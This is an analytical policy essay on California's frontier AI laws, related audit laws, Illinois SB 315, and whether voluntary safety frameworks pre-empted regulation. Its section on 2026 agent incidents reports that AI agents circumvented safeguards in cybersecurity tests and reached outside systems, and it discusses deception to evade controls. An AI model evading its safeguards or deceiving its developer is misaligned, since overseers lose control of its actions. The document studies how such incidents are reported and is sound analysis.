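A company could also keep two documents, a cautious one for the state and a more ambitious voluntary policy for the public. It is unclear whether the second would be enforceable under SB 53. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the law, defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A detailed voluntary policy fits that definition, so the Attorney General could argue that the company has to follow both. The company would reply that it had published only one of them as its framework.

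### How a developer can lawfully weaken its framework

A company that wants to drop a promise can do so in four steps:

1. It adopts the change. No official has to approve it. However, if the framework sets its own procedure for changes, such as a vote of the board, the company must follow that procedure, because it has to comply with the whole document.
2. It decides whether the change is "material", a term SB 53 does not define. Only a material change triggers the next step.
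3. Within 30 days, it publishes the new framework and a justification. It may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.
4. From then on it follows the weaker version.

It is unclear which version of a framework applies during the 30 days a company has to publish a change. Suppose a company drops a biological-weapons test from its framework on 1 June, releases a model on 3 June and publishes the change on 30 June. If the new framework applies from the day the company adopted it, the release was lawful, and the public learned of the change almost four weeks after it. If the new framework applies only from publication, the company broke the old one. The second reading fits the purpose of a law about published promises, but the company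 could answer that the 30 days would be of little use if it could not act on the change in the meantime. A court would have to decide which reading is correct.

The transparency report due with each new model reduces the problem a little, because an attentive reader on 3 June might notice that one of the usual risk assessments was missing.

The duty to follow the framework still has some force. A company cannot excuse a breach by changing the rule afterwards, so one that skipped a required test in May and removed it from the framework in June has still broken the law. It also cannot abandon its framework or stop addressing any of the ten required subjects. If managers dropped a test to meet a launch date but justified the change publicly by calling the test uninformative, they would probably have made a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits.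 Proving that would take internal emails or a witness.

These limits would have done little to stop Anthropic in February 2026 from dropping its general promise to pause. SB 53 holds a company to its framework only until the company changes it. If the promise had been part of Anthropic's SB 53 framework, the company could have removed it under the same limits, and it did publish its reasons with the new version.

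### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

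The clause at issue requires special safeguards to keep a model that reaches the high level for cybersecurity from acting on its own account, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the clause. It said the extra safeguards are needed only when a model has high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

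Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests.

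The second point is a weaker legal argument than it looks. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its framework, not to prove that a model is safe. If the framework lets OpenAI rely on substitute tests and expert judgment, an uncertain result may be enough. SB 53 leaves it to the company to decide whether that is a sensible way to release a powerful hacking tool.

The timing is harder for OpenAI to explain. If the safety report only clarified what the framework had always meant, there was no breach. If the report changed the rule, OpenAI modified its framework on the day it released the model, and would have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It is harder to hold a company to its rules if it can clarify them on launch day.

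OpenAI's good faith might not protect it, because the law's good-faith exception covers false statements, not failures to follow a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the clause meant, and it could rule either way. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project's reading. But a framework is not a contract, and courts also tend to be cautious about penalising someone under an unclear rule.

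The Midas Project could not take the question to court itself, because only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties. The Attorney General's office told Fortune, which published Nolan's article, that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It had announced no enforcement action by then, and it is unclear whether it has since. The article mentions possible fines in the millions, but SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so fines that large would require several violations.

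Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He is right that the law requires little, but a low standard can still be hard to enforce, and this dispute was about a sentence OpenAI had written for itself.

### Were the 2026 agent incidents reportable?

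OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its AI agents had circumvented safeguards during cybersecurity tests and accessed outside computer systems (MLex (2026)). SB 53 required the company to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services only if such an event qualified as a "critical safety incident". Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The cases fit the ordinary meaning of "loss of control", but the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and MLex mentions none. An unsupervised cyberattack can count as harm from a catastrophic risk, but only if the harm is on the scale the law calls catastrophic.

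That leaves the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls.

An agent can get round a safeguard without deceiving anyone, for example by finding and using an unguarded route to the internet. It has used deception if it disguises its traffic or gives a false account of what it is doing. The answer therefore depends on what the agents did to avoid notice, not on how far they got.

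The exception for tests probably does not help the developer, because it covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. These incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, which are designed to find out whether a model can break into a target. A developer might argue that such a test calls for getting round defences, but that argument is stronger for the practice target's defences than for the barriers around the test.

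The last requirement is that the behaviour show a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have had some difficulty denying this, because it called the incidents a "warning shot" about AI systems going beyond human control. It could still argue that the warning concerned future models.

SB 53 probably required developers to report an incident in which agents hid their actions from the developer, but probably not one in which agents escaped without hiding it. This is odd for a law about catastrophic risk, since an open escape into other people's computers can be as dangerous as a concealed one.

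The public might not learn whether a company had reported an incident, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the information will be anonymised and combined. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the office, but a company breaking its framework is not in itself one of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

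### What California's two audit laws add

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with the people who check AI systems but do not require developers to be checked.

The laws respond to a problem that had kept several earlier bills from requiring independent audits. In July 2026, *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, listed SB 53 and three other bills that had required such audits in earlier versions, and noted that California had still not enacted a requirement. The committee thought the main obstacle was that nobody had settled who may conduct an audit, what standards apply, and who holds the auditor to account. The California Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups had made that point in a letter on AB 1405, calling the current AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent".

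SB 813 creates a category of approved assessors called independent verification organizations. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set out how assessors can apply for this status, what expertise and independence they need, and how they can lose it. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an assessor may charge a company a market rate for an assessment but may not accept payment that depends on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a company can still choose its assessor and switch to a different one the next year.

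SB 813 does not require developers to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit to operate in the state. An earlier version would have set up a state commission to write safety standards for AI systems. Legislators removed the commission and the standards on 24 August, according to BSA, a software trade group that still thought the bill premature.

Companies do have one new reason to volunteer for an audit. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. That would mostly help a defendant show that it had been careful, but it might also help a plaintiff ask why a rich developer had never been audited.

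AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, but audits remain optional for frontier developers. The Government Operations Agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered AI audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must be independent of the companies they audit and must not retaliate against whistleblowers. The agency can remove auditors from the register and refer them to the Attorney General.

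OpenAI and Anthropic supported both bills, though OpenAI said it would prefer Congress to require independent assessments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further in June, calling for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for the government to block those that fail. In 2024 his company had asked legislators to reduce the state's power to act before any harm occurred.

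### The audit duty in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, making Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law closely follows SB 53, including the duty to publish and follow a framework, but also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

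| | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Independent audit of compliance | Voluntary | Every year from January 2028 |
| Public account of the audit | None required | High-level summary on the developer's website |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

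The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the reporting deadline comes from the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

Auditors in Illinois will have access to whatever they reasonably need. They must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency can see the full report.

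An audit like this would have helped with the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The Midas Project had to infer from published documents that safeguards were missing, whereas an auditor could have checked the company's records and questioned the staff who made the decision. The audit would not have settled what an ambiguous clause meant, but the auditor could have recommended clearer wording before the next release.

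The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer with weak rules can pass. The organizations that SB 813 creates are supposed to assess the risks of the models themselves, which is more useful, but no developer has to request an assessment.

California may benefit from the Illinois audits anyway. A company that operates in both states will probably use much the same framework in each. If an Illinois summary showed that the company had ignored part of its framework, California's Attorney General could use the summary as a lead.

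A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require outside audits nationally and override state laws that impose new substantive obligations on frontier developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026. It had not advanced by September, MLex reported.

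## Is this a case of self-regulation heading off law?

This is only partly a case of self-regulation heading off law. The companies' promises did not stop the campaign for SB 1047 or persuade the legislature to reject it, and nothing Newsom is known to have said or written shows that they led him to veto it. Their clearest effect came a year later, when legislators used company frameworks as the model for SB 53. It is hard to say whether this weakened SB 53, because SB 1047 had drawn on the same frameworks and demanded much more.

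### How promises can head off a law

Pre-emptive self-regulation is voluntary action by an industry that makes a binding law less likely, or weaker. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) explained in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* how it can work, using pollution as an example. Winning a law takes campaigners time and money, so companies can sometimes avoid one by cleaning up just enough that the further improvement a law would bring is not worth the effort. This deters campaigners by making them better off, whereas companies usually deter competitors by making their prospects worse.

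Suppose, as an invented example, that a law would be worth 60 to campaigners and would cost them 40 to win. They would gain 20 overall, so they campaign. The companies then adopt voluntary measures worth 25 to the campaigners. The law would now add only 35, less than the cost of winning it, so the campaigners stop. They end up with 25 instead of 20, and the companies avoid the law. Any voluntary measures worth more than 20 would have been enough.

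Both sides gain in this example, and Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists, has argued that the public is unlikely to lose from such bargains. In the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), he pointed out that campaigners who stop still have the resources they saved and can return if the industry does too little. But the example depends on the measures lasting. If companies can drop the measures once the campaign has disbanded, the measures are worth less than 25 to campaigners who think ahead.

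There is some evidence for both halves of the theory. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat. This doesn't show that campaigners then gave up. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested the other half, that voluntary action weakens campaigns for law, in experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter rules, especially when every company in the industry had joined. People in an experiment have less at stake than a legislator or campaign group dealing with a real bill, so the effect may be smaller in real politics.

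The chemical industry came close to meeting that industry-wide condition. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's American trade association required its members to take part in its safety programme, Responsible Care. According to Lyon, one of the programme's main goals was to head off government intervention.

Voluntary action can also make a law more likely. Lyon gives the example of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. In 1988 DuPont volunteered to stop making them by 1999, which showed regulators that a complete phase-out was affordable. Two years later governments tightened the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone, to require one by 2000. DuPont was ahead of its competitors in developing substitutes, so it gained from a rule that forced those competitors to switch.

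In other models the pressure comes from government. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) studies agreements that polluters join because legislators may otherwise act. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) lets lobbying affect how likely the law is to pass. A company can then fight a threatened law as well as make promises to head it off. In the invented example, lobbying that halved the chance of the law passing would cut its expected value to campaigners from 60 to 30. That is less than the 40 it would cost to win, so they would stop even if the companies had promised nothing.

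### Why the bill's sponsors carried on

SB 1047's sponsors kept pushing the bill, and both houses passed it by wide margins. So the mechanism that Maxwell and his co-authors describe failed at the step where they expect it to work. There are at least three plausible reasons.

One is that the sponsors did not think the promises were worth much. Senator Wiener repeatedly said that nobody could enforce them. If the sponsors in the example had valued the voluntary measures at 10 instead of 25, the law would still have added 50, more than enough to justify the cost. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of several approaches to AI governance, gives the same reason for doubting such commitments, since laboratories define safety, judge whether they have met their own definition and interpret the results. A company can also change a safety policy with a board vote, whereas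 a factory that has installed cleaner equipment is unlikely to remove it.

The promises also made the bill easier to defend. Supporters could point to the White House commitments, as CBS News reported, and that gave some reassurance to legislators who worried that the bill was unworkable. If the promises had reduced the cost of winning from 40 to 30, a law that added 35 would still have been worth pursuing. The theory above treats that cost as fixed, but DuPont's case suggests that voluntary action can lower it, and Anthropic's favourable report on its own policy probably had a similar effect in Sacramento.

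Finally, too few companies had made promises. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled a group of firms that all face the same threat. Each firm would rather leave the voluntary work to the others, since every firm benefits if the threat goes away, but they found that some would join anyway. Frontier AI in 2024 looked much like this. A handful of companies had frameworks, and others had only promised to write one. The investors and start-ups that fought the bill had mostly promised nothing.

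The promises did not end public demand for a law either. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll that year found 86% of Americans in favour of mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slowed development. Support might have been higher without the promises.

The governor could stop the bill alone. In a clear case of pre-emptive self-regulation, companies would have made promises in response to the threat of a law, opponents would have used those promises to argue against it, and the promises would have affected the governor's decision. The companies would probably then have relaxed their promises, and no law would have followed.

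### Timing

The main promises came too early to be a response to SB 1047, so if the companies were trying to avoid a law, it was a federal one. Seven companies made the White House commitments seven months before Wiener introduced the bill, and Anthropic and OpenAI also published their frameworks before he introduced it.

It is not clear that AI companies were trying to avoid regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that OpenAI openly called for licensing powerful models in 2023. A company trying to avoid regulation does not usually ask for it, although licensing might have suited a market leader by keeping smaller rivals out.

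The White House commitments also resemble the programmes that governments set up when they can't pass a law. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that such programmes may be weak tools that officials use when political opposition rules out stronger ones. In climate policy, for example, President Clinton proposed energy taxes in early 1993, dropped them by June in the face of opposition, and offered subsidies and voluntary programmes later that year. Biden had no frontier AI law to abandon, but he too was working without Congress. He used the binding power he had to issue the executive order three months after the first commitments, so his administration evidently did not think the promises were enough.

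Days after the White House announced the AI labs' commitments, Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it remained to be seen whether they would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

Two later sets of promises coincided with votes on the bill. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments on the day the California Senate first passed it, and NIST announced its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on the day of the Senate's final vote. National governments arranged both, and there is no sign that either was aimed at California. Such agreements take longer than a week to negotiate, though the companies may have welcomed the publicity at a difficult time.

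### Use in the argument

Although the voluntary commitments were made for another purpose, OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition used them against SB 1047. The commitments were a supporting point in the opponents' case about federal authority, liability and start-ups, whereas Responsible Care was central to the chemical industry's defence.

Supporters cited the same promises at least as effectively, and most members of both houses voted for the bill.

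Lyon identified a less direct way voluntary programmes can work against a law. If an industry expects the government to offer a friendly voluntary scheme once a bill fails, it has more reason to spend money to defeat the bill. The Chamber's coalition hinted at such an alternative by suggesting that Newsom could issue an executive order instead. The AI Safety Institute was also available to work with companies whatever California did. It is hard to know how much this mattered, because the bill exposed its opponents to lawsuits, which was reason enough to fight it.

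### Effect on the governor's decision

The theory is about campaigners deciding whether to keep spending, but a governor faces a similar choice when he weighs what a law would add to existing safeguards against what he thinks it would cost. To extend the invented example, suppose Newsom had valued the law at 60 without the promises and at 35 with them. If he had put its cost to California at 30, he would have signed it either way, and at 80 he would have vetoed it either way. The promises could have changed the outcome only if he had put the cost between 35 and 60.

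Newsom's public remarks suggest that he thought the bill would be a heavy burden, and MPR News (2024) reported that he considered its requirements onerous for the state's leading AI companies. The remarks don't suggest that he thought companies' voluntary safety promises had made the law less useful, and his veto message did not mention those promises.

Newsom's silence about the commitments is weak evidence that they did not sway him, because a governor accused of favouring the tech industry would have good reason not to say that he trusted it. But he did cite other work that he preferred to the bill, and he already had the Chamber's argument about the commitments, so he could have repeated that argument if it had impressed him.

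Lobbying is a better-documented rival explanation. KQED reported that industry insiders lobbied the governor's office heavily during the month Newsom had to decide on the bill. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* adds that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist, and attributes the veto to donors and presidential ambition. It is an opinion piece that infers Newsom's motive from his connections, so it doesn't prove this. If it is right, the industry prevailed through ordinary political influence, which Lyon distinguishes from self-regulation.

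The two kinds of influence could have worked together. A governor under pressure from donors might find it easier to give way if he believed the largest companies were behaving responsibly. Newsom's known statements neither confirm this nor rule it out.

### What happened to the promises after the veto

If companies had made promises only to avoid a law, we would expect them to relax those promises once the law was no longer a threat. Anthropic and OpenAI did relax theirs, and Anthropic's first revision came only a month after the veto.

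The dates do not fit the explanation well. Anthropic had probably been drafting that revision before the veto. When it dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, SB 53 was already in force, so the threat of a California law had not gone away. A law may reduce the incentive to promise more than it requires, since the extra promises no longer give a company political protection, but Anthropic gave other reasons for the change.

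Competition explains most of the same facts. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that when one laboratory weakens its standards, others face market incentives to follow. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments can't separate the two explanations, because they cover conduct up to December 2024, with no earlier scores for comparison. Not every company cut back after the veto, as Google DeepMind added to its framework.

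### Whether a law followed

The push for legislation resumed soon after the veto. In a press release on the California State Senate website, one of SB 1047's backers said that the bill had started a national movement and "we're just getting started". Overriding a veto would have been unusual, as the Los Angeles Times noted, so Wiener wrote a new bill, which became SB 53.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the act would also make large developers publish and implement a framework. Illinois followed in July 2026. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which commits them to giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). If the promises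 were meant to keep frameworks voluntary, they did not succeed.

### Four ways to read the episode

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and no California law has since imposed the bill's strictest duties. The simplest reading is that voluntary safety promises prevented those duties from becoming law. That would require evidence that the promises influenced Newsom, and his known reasons for the veto suggest other causes.

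The promises may also have delayed regulation. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an article in the Review of Economic Studies, models activists, companies and regulators together and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. The California Chamber asked Newsom to wait a year, and he signed SB 53 a year later. But he said he wanted time for evidence, not to see whether companies would keep their word. The delay was also shorter in practice than it looks, because SB 1047's audits and largest penalties would not have begun until January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect. California lost a year of compulsory safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

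The stronger case is that California got a weaker law. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI had failed, while more modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" had become law. None of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York required developers to be able to shut a model down, one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions. New York's legislators also dropped compulsory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. The California Chamber's coalition had objected that SB 1047 went beyond voluntary commitments. The legislature passed the bill anyway, but the law that California eventually adopted stays much closer to what companies had already promised.

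However, company lobbying and the threat of federal preemption could each have weakened SB 53 even without the companies' promises. Illinois requires annual audits, which neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments included, so existing promises did not limit legal requirements everywhere.

The remaining reading is that company frameworks served as a draft for the law. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford argues that practices need to work voluntarily before legislators make them mandatory. He warns that rules can turn out badly, citing the National Environmental Policy Act, under which some full reviews of clean-energy and infrastructure projects have taken more than four or five years. SB 53 fits his account because it made an existing practice mandatory.

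CSIS calls this process a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". While states were debating their bills, Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law and recommended it to legislators. SB 53 went further in one respect, requiring developers to address security measures such as the protection of model weights, which CSIS was surprised that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic's role was a little like DuPont's, since its experience suggested that the cost was bearable, and a law would also bind its rivals. But DuPont's offer led to a stricter treaty, whereas Anthropic had asked for less than SB 1047 demanded.

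The frameworks may have served as a draft for legislation and also led to a weaker law, since a law based on what companies already do is easier to pass and changes less. The two readings differ over what would have happened without the frameworks. On the weaker-law reading, California would have passed something stricter, while on the draft reading, opponents could have called the whole idea untested and the state might have passed nothing.

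SB 1047 is the best evidence on whether self-regulation headed off law. Legislators had the same frameworks to work from when they wrote SB 1047 as when they wrote SB 53, yet SB 1047 asked for much more. The frameworks explain much of what is in SB 53, but its omissions seem to come from the veto and the bargaining over the bill.

### What evidence would settle it

The most useful records would be the governor's office's staff analyses of SB 1047, early drafts of the veto message and notes of meetings in September 2024. These could show whether anyone advised Newsom that voluntary commitments made the bill less necessary. A draft that relied on those commitments would strongly support the view that self-regulation prevented a law, even though the final message left them out. Notes showing that his staff already had a narrower bill in mind would instead support the view that it led to delay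 or a weaker law.

For the later stage, emails about SB 53 between Wiener's office, the governor's staff and the companies might show who asked legislators to remove the audits, and why. Voluntary practice limited the law if companies argued that no developer had ever agreed to annual audits, but probably didn't if they threatened to seek a veto or federal preemption.

Internal company documents from 2023 could settle the question of motive. A memo recommending the White House commitments as a way to slow down Congress, for example, would make the timing look different. But motive and effect are separate, since a company could have hoped to prevent a law and failed, or signed in good faith and still given opponents a useful argument.

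Researchers could also repeat the experiments of Malhotra and colleagues with AI as the subject. They could tell half of a group of state officials about company safety frameworks, tell the other half nothing, and ask both whether they would support a bill like SB 1047. A second version could add that the companies may rewrite the frameworks whenever they like. The results would show whether such promises reduce officials' support for a law, and whether the effect persists once officials know how easily a company can change them. They would not show what Newsom was thinking in 2024.
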